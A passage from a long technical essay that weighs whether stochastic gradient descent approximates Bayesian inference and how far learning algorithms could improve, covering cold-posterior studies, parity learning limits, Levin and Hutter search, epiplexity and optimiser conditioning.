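where L is now the average log loss on n training examples, and D measures how freely SGD spreads through the region. Statisticians call this tempering: the likelihood counts, but raised to a power, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's repair of Bayes' rule. When nD equals 1, SGD gives the evidence exactly the weight that Bayes' rule does. D varies from region to region, so SGD ends up concentrated in some areas more heavily than the posterior because it can't easily reach the others.

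The formula contains no prior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker multiply it by any chosen prior to get a posterior, so the correspondence covers how SGD weights evidence but not its initial bias toward particular solutions. The result also requires large batches, a small learning rate and a distribution that has settled. The ICLR 2026 abstract restricts the claim to "vanilla SGD" and to a local steady state, "if it exists". The theory does not yet cover Adam, which can spread at several different rates during one run.

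Their experiments support the diffusion picture better than the match with the posterior. They continued training three small language models, of roughly 1 to 33 million parameters, on text the models had already learned. The predicted power law explained 98% of the variation in how far the parameters had moved, on a logarithmic scale. They tested the match with the posterior on a toy problem, classifying points from two interlocking crescents. They trained many identical networks, grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share with an approximate posterior. Plain SGD favoured one cluster too strongly, but after tempering the two distributions were almost identical, with a divergence of 0.009. However, D depends on a length scale that the researcher has to choose, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose it by checking which values made their theoretical distribution fit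 the solutions SGD had found. The agreement therefore shows that one adjustable number can account for the difference between SGD and the posterior on a toy problem, but not that the theory can predict that difference in advance.

### Counting where training ends

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) tested the second sense empirically in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They compared P_SGD(f|S), the probability that training on a dataset S produces a function f, with P_B(f|S), the posterior probability of f. They identified each function by the labels it gives to a small test set, usually of 100 images. With two classes, 100 images allow 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions, all of which fit the training data perfectly.

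The estimate of P_SGD comes from training between 10,000 and a million copies of a network, each from random initial weights. Each copy stopped training after the first pass through the data in which it classified every training example correctly. The estimate for each function is the fraction of copies that learned it.

P_B is harder to estimate. It is the probability that random parameters produce f, given that they fit the whole training set. Drawing parameters at random and keeping those that fit is impractical, because almost no draw would classify all 10,000 examples correctly. Mingard and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs for any set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve. An infinitely wide network with random parameters is a Gaussian process. They could sample from its posterior directly when the loss was squared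 error, but they needed a further approximation for cross-entropy, the version of log loss used for classification. They suspect this approximation made the match look worse than it was.

The main experiments used four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, sorted into odd and even), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing, sorted into two groups), IMDb film reviews, and radar measurements of the ionosphere. The image experiments used 10,000 training examples, the reviews 45,000, and the radar data 301. The networks included a plain one with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, convolutional networks (which look for the same local patterns all over an image), and an LSTM (an older design for text).

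For the plain network on MNIST, they drew a million samples from each distribution. The average probability of a function was about 10⁻³⁰, yet the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total probability under both methods. The two probabilities for each of these functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of SGD's runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's posterior samples. The agreement also held for Adam and three other optimisers, and it became much closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 examples.

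Mingard and colleagues explain this by treating the loss as a landscape. Some functions occupy a larger volume of parameter space than others, in some cases by hundreds of orders of magnitude. A function with a huge volume probably also has a huge basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which SGD reaches it. If the volumes differ this much, the exact route SGD takes hardly affects which function it finds.

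The explanation implies that the match should get worse when the volumes are more equal, and it did. With 20% of the MNIST training labels randomised, the functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the training runs. The errors moved apart as well:

| Experiment (squared error as the loss) | Average test error, gradient training | Average test error, Gaussian process |
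|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| MNIST, Adagrad, trained for longer | 1.53% | 1.61% |
| Ionosphere, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% |
| MNIST, 20% of labels randomised | 13.4% | 5.80% |

On clean labels, neither method was consistently better. On corrupted labels, gradient training made more than twice as many errors, so how closely SGD approximates the posterior depends on the data. Ordinary text also has a good deal of randomness, since several different words could often come next, so the clean-label result may not carry over to language models. However, a model that predicts probabilities is under less pressure to memorise noise than one that must get every training label right.

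Mingard and colleagues wanted to explain why networks with far more parameters than examples generalise at all, when most of the functions that fit the data would do no better than guessing. For that purpose the remaining discrepancies are second-order effects, as they call them, but the same effects can look large to someone who wants a better learning algorithm. With Adam and cross-entropy on MNIST, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32, 2.20% for batches of 128 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate brought the error for batches of 512 down to 2.14%. With squared error, larger batches did better. Adam behaved much like Adagrad, and RMSprop like Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. P_SGD stayed strongly correlated with P_B in all these cases, but the correlation is on a scale that covers many orders of magnitude, so it can be strong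 even when one setting makes half as many errors as another.

Methods with similar error rates don't always find similar functions, either. Mingard and colleagues also tested the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical model of gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with vanishingly small steps. Its average error on MNIST was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the Gaussian process. Yet the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's runs.

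Nobody could repeat this experiment directly on a large model. Doubling the size of the test set roughly squares the number of networks to train, and even 10,000 training runs of a modern language model are infeasible. The reference posterior is also an idealisation. A Gaussian process fixes how similar any two inputs are before any labels are used, whereas a network of finite width can learn new features from the data, and large models may gain most from this. Mingard and colleagues note that researchers who sampled the posteriors of finite networks had found larger differences from SGD.

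### When the posterior predicts badly

That was the finding of Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*. They sampled parameters from

p(θ) ∝ exp(−U(θ)/T)

where U is minus the logarithm of the likelihood times the prior, and T is a temperature. At T = 1 this is the Bayesian posterior. A temperature of 1/10 counts every example ten times, as if the dataset contained ten copies of itself, and narrows the prior in the same proportion. At T = 0 only the most probable settings remain.

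They tested a 20-layer network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and another network on IMDb reviews. In both cases the true posterior predicted worse than a single network trained by SGD. Cooling the posterior, which means lowering its temperature T below 1, removed this disadvantage. Bayesians call this improvement the cold-posterior effect. The photograph network improved markedly below T = 1/10 and still did better than SGD at T = 1/10,000. The best temperatures for the review network were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

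The improvement from cooling contradicts what should happen if the prior and the likelihood are right. For the coin, a temperature of 1/10 makes 8 heads in 10 flips count as 80 in 100, which raises the prediction from 0.75 to 0.794 and adds an expected loss of 0.008 bits. Cooling can help only if some condition of the optimality proof fails. It also gives the data more weight, whereas SafeBayes did better by giving the data less.

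Wenzel and colleagues looked for the condition that failed. They first suspected their sampler, so they tested it on artificial data, made by drawing a network from the prior and recording its outputs. On this data T = 1 was best, as the proof requires, and their sampler agreed closely with a slower, more reliable one. Changing the batch size made little difference. The effect also remained when they removed tricks such as data augmentation, which adds flipped and shifted copies of the training images, though they considered that test slightly inconclusive.

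The prior seemed a more likely cause. Like most researchers in the field, they had given each parameter an independent bell curve. When they drew random networks from this prior and ran them on real photographs, a typical network assigned nearly all the photographs to the same few classes. Making the bell curves wider or narrower did not remove the effect, and in a separate test the effect was stronger in deeper and wider networks. They concluded that the prior was implicated but might not be the only cause.

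Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used far more computation and reached a different result. Their method was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving over the posterior and converges to the exact distribution if it runs long enough. Each gradient uses the full dataset, and a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the data, so they spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips. Their Bayesian networks needed no cooling and clearly outperformed both standard training and deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the cold-posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which they left out.

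Augmentation leads to undercounting the evidence, because a photograph and its mirror image carry more information than the photograph alone but are given the weight of one example. Cooling the posterior partly corrects for this. Augmentation can't fully explain Wenzel and colleagues' results, though, because the network they trained on movie reviews didn't use it.

Izmailov and colleagues' sampler was also imperfect. About 91% of its predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the reviews passed a standard convergence check, but some individual parameters clearly failed it. Their Bayesian networks also did surprisingly badly when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data, a situation the optimality proof does not cover. Izmailov and colleagues also found that samplers that needed less compute, including Langevin dynamics with random batches, gave different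 predictions from the long chains. Hennick and De Baerdemacker used this kind of Langevin method to stand in for the posterior.

Later work has found several causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three factors in its title on its own. Curation matters because dataset builders tend to keep only clear examples, whose labels are more reliable than the likelihood assumes. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation explains only part of the effect, and researchers have struggled to identify exactly which set-ups produce it. Priors informed by data seemed to weaken it in small models and strengthen it in larger ones. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a cold-posterior effect always indicates underfitting, meaning that the ordinary posterior fits the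 data less closely than it should. It also argues that changing the prior helps only in some cases.

These results are mixed evidence for the claim that SGD is near the ideal. Izmailov and colleagues improved on standard training with the same architecture, so SGD does not get everything it could out of each example. But their method is far less efficient per FLOP. Wenzel and colleagues ran SGD for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, so one sample from a long chain takes on the order of a hundred times as much compute as a whole training run. We would expect this from Cannell's third premise, and it leaves open his exception for data-starved learners.

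### Learning inside the prompt

Large language models also learn without any change to their parameters. Given a few examples of a task in the prompt, they often continue the pattern correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning. SGD trains the network but does not run during in-context learning, so one of the two could approximate Bayesian inference more closely than the other.

There is a theoretical reason to expect in-context prediction to be roughly Bayesian. Suppose a network trains on millions of sequences of coin flips, each generated by a new coin whose bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the posterior predictive, which here is Laplace's rule. A network that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore predict heads with probability 0.75 after 8 heads in 10 flips, whether or not its internal computation resembled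 Bayes' rule.

Now suppose that 90% of the training coins were exactly fair and only 10% had a random bias. After the same ten flips, the best prediction is about 0.55. Both networks would be ideal for their own training data, yet they would make very different predictions from the same prompt, because the mixture of tasks in the training data acts as the prior.

The argument applies only to a network that has reached the minimum and has enough capacity to compute the right answer, on sequences like those it trained on. Nobody knows the true distribution of tasks in human text, so we have no exact posterior predictive to compare a large model with. We can still check whether its predictions are consistent with each other. When the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of its next predictions, weighted by the probability it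 assigns to each outcome. Laplace's rule passes this test. Its 0.75 becomes 10/13 after another head and 9/13 after a tail, and 0.75 × 10/13 + 0.25 × 9/13 = 0.75. A model that fails is not following Bayes' rule under any prior, but passing doesn't rule out a poor prior.

The statisticians Wang and Holmes hypothesize more generally that good learning algorithms are close to Bayes-optimal for some unknown distribution of tasks. They suggest that we can treat an algorithm that does well on a wide range of problems as if it were Bayesian inference with a prior that happens to suit those problems.

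This is plausible, but the word "unknown" makes the hypothesis easy to satisfy, because it is easy to find some distribution that an algorithm suits. Even a learner that ignores its data and always answers 50% is exactly Bayes-optimal for the patternless labels of the no-free-lunch theorem. The hypothesis only matters if the distribution resembles the tasks people care about. Good results are weaker evidence of this than they may seem, because they only show that an algorithm beats its known rivals. To be near-optimal, it must also do about as well as any algorithm nobody has tried, and an AI looking for a better learning algorithm would be searching among those.

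### The posterior of which prior?

Even if SGD matched the posterior perfectly in every network, one trained network would still be a single draw, and other learners could beat it. The averaged predictions of many such networks would approach the best possible expected log loss on the same data, but only if real problems were distributed like the functions that randomly initialised networks compute, and there is no reason they should be. The random networks that sorted nearly all photographs into the same few classes had a well-defined posterior, yet sampling it more faithfully gave worse predictions than SGD did.

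Mingard and colleagues conclude that if P_SGD is close to P_B, the preference for functions that generalise comes mainly from the network before training, and SGD mostly preserves it. This is a reason to doubt a low ceiling, because the architecture is then the place to look for improvement. In a small example on Fashion-MNIST, they added max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of the image, to a convolutional network. The most probable function with a single error became more probable under both the posterior and Adam, and Adam's average error fell from 2.25% to 1.96%. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that changing the scale of the bell curves over parameters made little difference, and took this to suggest that the architecture does more to shape the prior over functions. A self-improving system could keep making such changes to the architecture, and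 SGD could track each new posterior as closely as the last.

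## What does mathematics say about the cost of learning?

Izmailov and colleagues got better predictions than SGD from the same data, but used far more computation. Bayes' rule takes every hypothesis into account, which can require more computation than anyone has. A cruder learner that needs twice the data but a millionth of the computation is far better per FLOP. Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how many steps a problem requires, can show how large this difference becomes in particular cases. It is much less useful for judging how far SGD is from the best algorithm for text.

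### The cost of exact inference

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. A belief network is a set of random variables, such as a disease, its causes and its symptoms, in which each variable depends directly on a few others. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

Belief networks are this hard because they can encode the puzzles. In one such puzzle, the task is to find out whether any assignment of 100 yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A belief network can encode this by setting each variable with a fair coin flip and adding one more variable that is true when every condition holds. The probability that this last variable is true equals the number of solutions divided by 2¹⁰⁰, so anyone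 who could compute it exactly would know whether the puzzle has a solution.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. A method that could estimate any conditional probability to within 0.4 could also find a solution that meets all the conditions, if one exists. It would first estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that all the conditions hold. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability is at least 0.1, so some solution has that variable true. If the estimate is lower, some solution has it false. Fixing the variable at that value and repeating the step for each of the others gives a complete solution after 100 estimates.

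These are worst-case results. In a tree-shaped belief network, for example, exact inference is fast. Finding the neural network parameters that best fit the data is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet SGD regularly fits its training data very well. Hardness proofs therefore rule out a fast method that always approximates the posterior, but they don't show that learning from ordinary data takes a lot of compute.

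### Ten bits out of a hundred

We can calculate the resources needed to learn parity, for example. Suppose each example is a string of 100 random bits. Its label is 1 if an odd number of ten particular bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to work out which ten bits matter, out of about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets.

A Bayesian who considers every set equally likely needs very little data. Each label eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets, so at least 44 examples are needed, and after 54 the chance that any wrong set survives is about one in a thousand. The obvious method is to test every set. A wrong set has an even chance of failing each example, so eliminating it takes two tests on average, and each test adds up ten bits. The total is about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations.

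Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, is much cheaper. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i matters and 0 if it doesn't. An example with bits x₁ to x₁₀₀ and label y then gives the equation

x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + x₁₀₀s₁₀₀ = y (mod 2)

where "mod 2" means that only the remainder after division by two counts. Slightly more than 100 examples usually give 100 independent equations, and solving them takes about 100³, or a million, operations. Elimination uses about twice as many examples as the Bayesian and about 350 million times less computation. It doesn't even use the fact that only ten bits matter.

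The difference grows quickly. With 20 relevant bits out of 200, there are 1.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets, but the minimum number of examples rises only to 91, and elimination takes about 8 million operations.

### Why gradients struggle with parity

Gradient descent uses averages over the data, whereas elimination uses individual examples. Computer scientists study learners that rely on averages with the statistical-query model. In this model, a learner can query the average of some quantity over the data but has no access to individual examples, and each answer is correct only to within some tolerance.

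Averages over the data reveal almost nothing about parity. A learner that has found nine of the ten relevant bits still predicts the label no better than a coin flip, so it gets no sign of progress until it has found the whole set. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that if the noise in the answers is constant, finding k relevant bits out of n takes a number of queries for such averages that grows at least as fast as nᵏ, even though about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the bits. With ten relevant bits, doubling the length of the string multiplies this minimum by about a thousand. The limit applies to gradient descent on any architecture, because a gradient over a large batch is an average of this kind.

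Barak and colleagues tested how close SGD comes to this limit. They trained fifteen kinds of small network on problems with every combination of n = 10, 20 or 30 bits and k = 2, 3 or 4 relevant bits, using batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For at least one learning rate, each network solved each problem within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts. Transformers and the smallest ordinary networks also succeeded, though less reliably with small batches. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, so SGD was near the limit for its class. The exponent increased on larger problems.

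The error usually stayed at the level of guessing for most of the run and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that SGD was making progress all along. Even at the start, the average gradient differs slightly between the bits that matter and those that don't, and repeated steps amplify the difference. In a simple case they analysed, with k relevant bits out of n, the difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2), ignoring factors that depend only on k. This is 10⁻⁹ for ten bits out of 100. Detecting a difference that small in an average takes about 10¹⁸ examples, whereas elimination needs about a hundred.

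SGD can therefore be near the limit for statistical query algorithms and still be vastly worse than a different kind of algorithm. An AI that searched only for better gradient methods would never find Gaussian elimination.

But elimination works reliably only if the labels it uses are correct. If 10% of labels are wrong, the chance that 100 equations are all correct is about one in 38,000, so a computer could still try random groups of examples until one gave a solution that fitted new data. With 1,000 bits, and so about 1,000 equations, the chance falls to about 10⁻⁴⁶, and trying random groups is no longer feasible. Researchers believe that any method for learning noisy parity takes about as many steps as the statistical-query limit suggests. Several cryptographic schemes depend on this, but nobody has proved it. Real data are usually noisy, so the enormous advantage of elimination may seldom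 be available.

The difficulty also depends on the learner being unable to choose the inputs. If it could choose them, it could ask for the label of one string, then flip the bits one at a time and ask again each time. The label changes only when the flipped bit matters, so 101 questions would identify the bits that matter without any search. Repeating each question would deal with the noise.

### Optimal up to a constant

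There are algorithms that provably match the best possible method for a very wide range of problems. Leonid Levin published one in 1973. Levin search runs every possible program at once and gives a program of l bits a share 2⁻ˡ of the running time. It checks every answer that a program produces and stops at the first correct one. If some l-bit program solves the problem in t steps, including the check, then Levin search needs at most

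2ˡ × t

steps. Parity suits it well, because checking a proposed set against the examples is easy. As the strings get longer, Levin search falls behind elimination only by a constant factor, so on large enough problems it would beat gradient descent.

The constant is 2ˡ, where l is the program's length in bits. If elimination takes 400 bits to write down, about as much as 50 characters of text, the constant is 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. For ten bits out of a hundred, the guaranteed limit is about 10¹²⁶ operations, while testing every set of ten takes fewer than 10¹⁵.

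Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed most of the multiplying factor. His algorithm runs three processes side by side. One goes through all possible proofs, looking for a proof that some program computes the desired function within a certain time. Another works out those time bounds for the input at hand. The third gets 80% of the computation and runs whichever program currently has the best bound. For any program p that provably solves the problem within time t(x) on input x, the total time is at most

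5 t(x) + d × (time to compute t(x)) + c

where d and c depend on p but not on x. For large inputs, the algorithm is usually only about five times slower than the fastest program with such a proof. But c grows with 2 to the power of the length of the proof in bits. A proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, already makes c larger than 10³⁰⁰. Hutter himself calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous". He does report that researchers have used Levin search, with care, to solve some difficult machine-learning problems, and he suggests that better theorem-provers might shrink his own constants. But the method needs a formal specification, and nobody has one for "write a good essay".

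Some problems have no best algorithm. Manuel Blum proved that, for certain functions, any program can be replaced by a much faster one that computes the same function. Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty by considering only programs that have a proof of correctness. There is no sign that practical learning problems lack a best algorithm.

Cannell relied on the same kind of guarantee when he argued that replacing neural networks with another universal representation would gain at most a constant factor. This is true, but a constant factor can be too large for any computer to make up for. Levin search is also optimal up to a constant, yet switching from it to elimination would be an enormous improvement.

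### SGD as a host for other algorithms

SGD looks much more powerful if someone can choose the initial weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that SGD can then match any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning the algorithm's number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The network's size is also polynomial, and the result holds even with some noise in the gradients. The initial weights encode the other algorithm, and training makes the network carry it out on the examples. SGD can learn parities efficiently this way.

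This works when SGD reads one example at a time but fails when it averages over large batches. Abbe and Sandon prove that, for gradient descent with noise of size σ and batches of m examples,

error ≥ 1/2 − (J/σ) (1/m + C)^(1/4)

Here J is the total gradient that the network would accumulate if trained on random labels. C measures how well one function from the class predicts another on average. For ten bits out of a hundred, C is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, and its fourth root is about 0.0005. So with very large batches, the network does barely better than guessing unless J is thousands of times larger than σ. With one example per batch, the bracket is greater than 1 and the bound usually rules nothing out.

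A theorem about which learning algorithms SGD can run implies that a limit on the update rule need not limit the whole system. An AI that discovered a better learning algorithm could build it into a network's starting weights and leave SGD unchanged. The theorem isn't evidence that SGD itself is a good learner, because the better algorithm has to be supplied first.

Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022) asked in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* whether a network could find the algorithm itself. They designed a network that reuses one small set of weights at every position and in every layer, so a few weights are enough to describe a short program. Random initial weights will occasionally describe a good one. SGD stores the examples in a separate memory layer, and the rest of the network runs the program on them. Training many copies from random starts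 and keeping the one that does best on fresh data gives a learner that can match any efficient learning algorithm of a fixed program size, including elimination.

This scheme discovers the program through restarts, since SGD never changes the weights that describe it. Goel and colleagues guarantee that each attempt succeeds with a probability of at least s^(−cs²), where s is the size of the program and c is a constant. Even if c were 1, a program with ten internal states could need 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, and they say their constants are far too large for practical use. However, they point out that a learner could find an algorithm that works across many related problems and reuse it without repeating the search. Similarly, an AI that improves learning algorithms can justify a search that takes a huge amount of computation if every later system benefits.

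### Searching many circuits at once

In the comments under *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, Cannell argued that ordinary SGD already performs this kind of search efficiently, because a sufficiently wide network contains all circuits up to some depth and SGD searches them together, reusing the parts they share. A fuller version of the argument, in the LessWrong discussion *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis*, claims an "exponential speedup" over testing the candidates one by one. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large random network contains small subnetworks that would learn the task well if trained alone. *Magna Alta Doctrina* adds that a connection in a neural network has an adjustable strength, while one in a binary circuit is either present or absent. Gradient descent can therefore move smoothly from one circuit to another.

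A wide network contains a great many possible circuits, since there are 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten neurons from a layer of a thousand. The gradient has only one number per parameter, so a network with a million parameters gets a million numbers at each step, far too few to score every circuit separately. Each number combines the effects of all the circuits that use that parameter. Sharing parts between circuits therefore speeds up the search only if the parts help before the rest of the circuit is in place.

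A circuit for the parity of ten bits can combine them two at a time, and many candidate circuits share these pairs. But the parity of any pair has zero correlation with the label, so the data provide no signal for strengthening a correct pair over a wrong one. A comment in *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis* raises this objection for image recognition. If no neuron in a hidden dog-recognising circuit correlates with dogs yet, SGD has no signal for giving those neurons more weight. Someone else in the discussion cited evidence that a network need not be very large to contain a given circuit approximately from the start, but SGD still has to find that circuit.

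Barak and colleagues tested whether widening a network speeds up learning. If a wide network searched in parallel, making it ten times wider should cut the number of training steps about tenfold. On parity with 3 relevant bits out of 40, extra width brought diminishing returns, and the number of steps eventually stopped falling. Training separate copies would not have helped much either, because none of a million runs finished far ahead of the rest.

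Cannell also said that, with enough data, a large network trained by SGD would do strictly better than exhaustive search, but it doesn't on these small problems. There are only 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of 30, and a simple loop could test them all in under a million operations. SGD had up to 100,000 steps, each taking thousands of operations. The claim is partly true, because SGD did far better than a blind search over parameters, which would take a number of steps exponential in n.

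Parity is an extreme case, though, because partial solutions are useless. In image recognition, an edge detector helps a little even before the network can recognise a dog, and SGD can build on it. So Cannell's picture is plausible for problems that break down into individually useful parts, but people disagree about how many important problems do. A participant in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* argued that SGD probably could not invent most mathematical concepts at any scale that fits in the universe, even though those concepts would help prediction. People mostly invent such concepts by reasoning, not by small adjustments. The participant's claim is an unproven intuition, and a trained model that can reason might not depend on SGD to invent these concepts.

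### Where SGD comes close

The best evidence for Cannell comes from studies of data generated by random networks. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022), by Jeon and Van Roy, gives an upper bound on the number of examples an ideal Bayesian needs to learn such a network. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is the number of parameters divided by the acceptable error. In *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?* (2022), Zhu, Jeon and Van Roy measured how many examples practical training needs.

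They created random "teacher" networks with one hidden layer, up to 128 inputs and up to 128 hidden neurons, and recorded their outputs with a little noise. They then trained new networks on these data, using Adam and an automatic search for the best width. With d inputs, M hidden neurons and a target error ε, the number of examples needed was roughly

N ≈ 1.8 dM/ε

at the lower noise level, and 1.1 dM/ε at the higher one. For 64 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and an error of 0.1, the first formula gives about 73,000 examples. This is the same pattern as in the bound for the ideal learner, although practical training did noticeably worse than the pattern when the target error was very small. The computation was also manageable. Across all the widths it tried, the method used each example roughly 1,600 to 1,900 times, and this number did not grow with the dataset.

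Earlier theory suggested this was impossible. For some networks with one hidden layer, gradient descent provably needs more than a polynomial number of examples or steps. Zhu and colleagues explain that those proofs concern the hardest networks, while their own measurements average over randomly drawn ones. The average usually matters more in practice, so the hardness proofs alone are weak evidence that SGD leaves much room for improvement.

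The match is less precise than the title suggests. The bound gives the most examples the ideal learner could need, but it may need far fewer, and Zhu and colleagues know of no tight lower bound for randomly drawn networks. The comparison also ignores constant factors. When they set the new network's width equal to the teacher's instead of searching for the best width, the error at the lower noise level was 2.8 times as high (geometric mean). A factor of that size would matter for self-improvement, but it wouldn't show up in a result that holds only "up to a constant." They left networks with several hidden layers for future work.

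### Learners with limited computation

Shannon entropy, the usual measure of information, assumes unlimited computation, so a measure of what data can teach a learner with limited computation would be useful. For example, a cryptographic generator can expand a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. A Bayesian with unlimited computation who knew the generator but not the seed would try all 2¹²⁸ seeds and have a total loss of about 128 bits. If the generator is secure, a practical learner can do little better than guess each bit, so its loss would be about a million bits and it could not approach the performance of the exact posterior.

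Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes this into account. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is its expected log loss. They call the length of the best program the epiplexity of the data. It represents the structure that a learner with that much computation can extract, while the remaining loss represents what looks random to it. The output of a secure generator has almost no epiplexity, because the best feasible program simply guesses.

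Under this measure, computation can create information that a learner can use. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, reached superhuman strength by learning only from games against itself. The rules of a game already determine the best moves, so a reasoner with unlimited computation would have gained nothing from practice. For a learner with limited computation, more computation can therefore partly replace more data. The order of the data also matters for such a learner. Language models learn English text better from left to right than in reverse, although both orders contain the same Shannon information.

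Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure cryptography is possible, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They note that this is very modest, far below the power-law growth they see in some natural data. Searching over all programs is infeasible, so they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. In their simpler method, the estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final value. These estimates can be used to compare datasets, but they can't show how much an undiscovered algorithm would extract from the data with the same computation.

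Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the computation needed to learn from natural text. One obstacle is a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which Finzi and colleagues discuss. Each formal system of mathematics has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and no proof in the system can show that a particular string's shortest description is longer than that limit. So nobody can prove that a particular trillion-word collection of text cannot be compressed below some large size. The theorem allows a description to be a program that runs for any length of time. If running time were limited, someone could in principle test every short program, but there are far too many.

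Barak and colleagues leave open how often real tasks, such as language processing and programming, contain searches like parity. The answer may depend on how many of the intermediate steps the data include. Suppose each parity example also listed the running total after each of the ten relevant bits, always in the same order. The learner could then find the bits one at a time, choosing from at most 100 candidates each time. It would have to consider about 1,000 possibilities instead of 17 trillion.

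## How much faster could an optimiser be?

Gradient methods learn parity badly, however much engineers refine them. Cannell's third premise is about the tasks that gradient methods can learn. He claims that on these tasks, corrections to SGD don't help enough to justify the extra compute they need. Whether he is right depends partly on which resource is measured. An optimiser can save training examples, FLOPs or sequential steps, and a method that is almost optimal in its use of one can still waste another.

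### One pass over fresh data

When fresh data are plentiful, SGD can get as much from each example as a method that stores all the data and solves for the best answer. The simplest case is learning an average. Suppose the learner sees numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, and its loss on each is ½(z − θ)². The gradient is θ − z, and SGD with a learning rate of 1/t at step t gives

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (1/t)(θₜ₋₁ − zₜ)

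This is exactly the running average. SGD uses each number once, then discards it, and reaches the same answer as a learner that kept them all.

Bottou and Le Cun, in *Large Scale Online Learning*, extended this result to models with many parameters. Their learner multiplies each gradient by a matrix Φ before taking the step. The ideal Φ is the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If Φ approaches H⁻¹ during training, then after t examples

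expected squared distance from the best θ ≈ tr(H⁻¹GH⁻¹)/t

where G measures the noise in the gradients at the best θ, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A batch learner, which fully minimises the loss on the same t examples, has the same error with the same constant. If the model is correct and the loss is the log loss, G equals H and the error reaches the Cramér-Rao bound, the lowest that any unbiased estimate can achieve. Near the end of training, then, a better update rule could get hardly anything more out of each fresh example.

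Bottou and Le Cun compared training methods on a single artificial neuron with 20 inputs. One pass over the data gave almost the same test error as repeated passes with a batch method, and took less time.

Replacing the matrix with a single learning rate can greatly increase the error, though. If the loss curves 10,000 times more sharply in one direction than in another, a learning rate that is ideal for the flat direction leaves a squared error in the steep direction about 5,000 times larger than the minimum. Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky proved in 1992 that averaging can replace the matrix. The learner takes steps that shrink more slowly than 1/t, then averages all the parameter settings it passed through. As t grows, the accuracy of this average approaches that of the batch solution.

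All of these results describe a learner that is already close to a single bowl-shaped minimum. They give little information about how long it takes to get that close, and most of the computation in training large networks goes into getting there.

### A long, narrow valley

A two-parameter loss shows why getting there can be slow:

L(x, y) = ½(10,000x² + y²)

This is a long valley with steep walls. Its condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is 10⁴. If the learning rate is above 0.0002, x overshoots by more at each step and the loss explodes. At 0.0002, however, each step reduces y by only 0.02%. The best learning rate for plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 9,999/10,001 per step, so cutting that distance a millionfold takes

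ln(10⁶) / ln(10,001/9,999) ≈ 69,000 steps

The conjugate gradient method chooses each direction so that the new step does not undo the progress of earlier ones. On a quadratic with thousands of parameters and the same condition number, it needs at most about 725 steps. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by H⁻¹ and reaches the minimum in one step.

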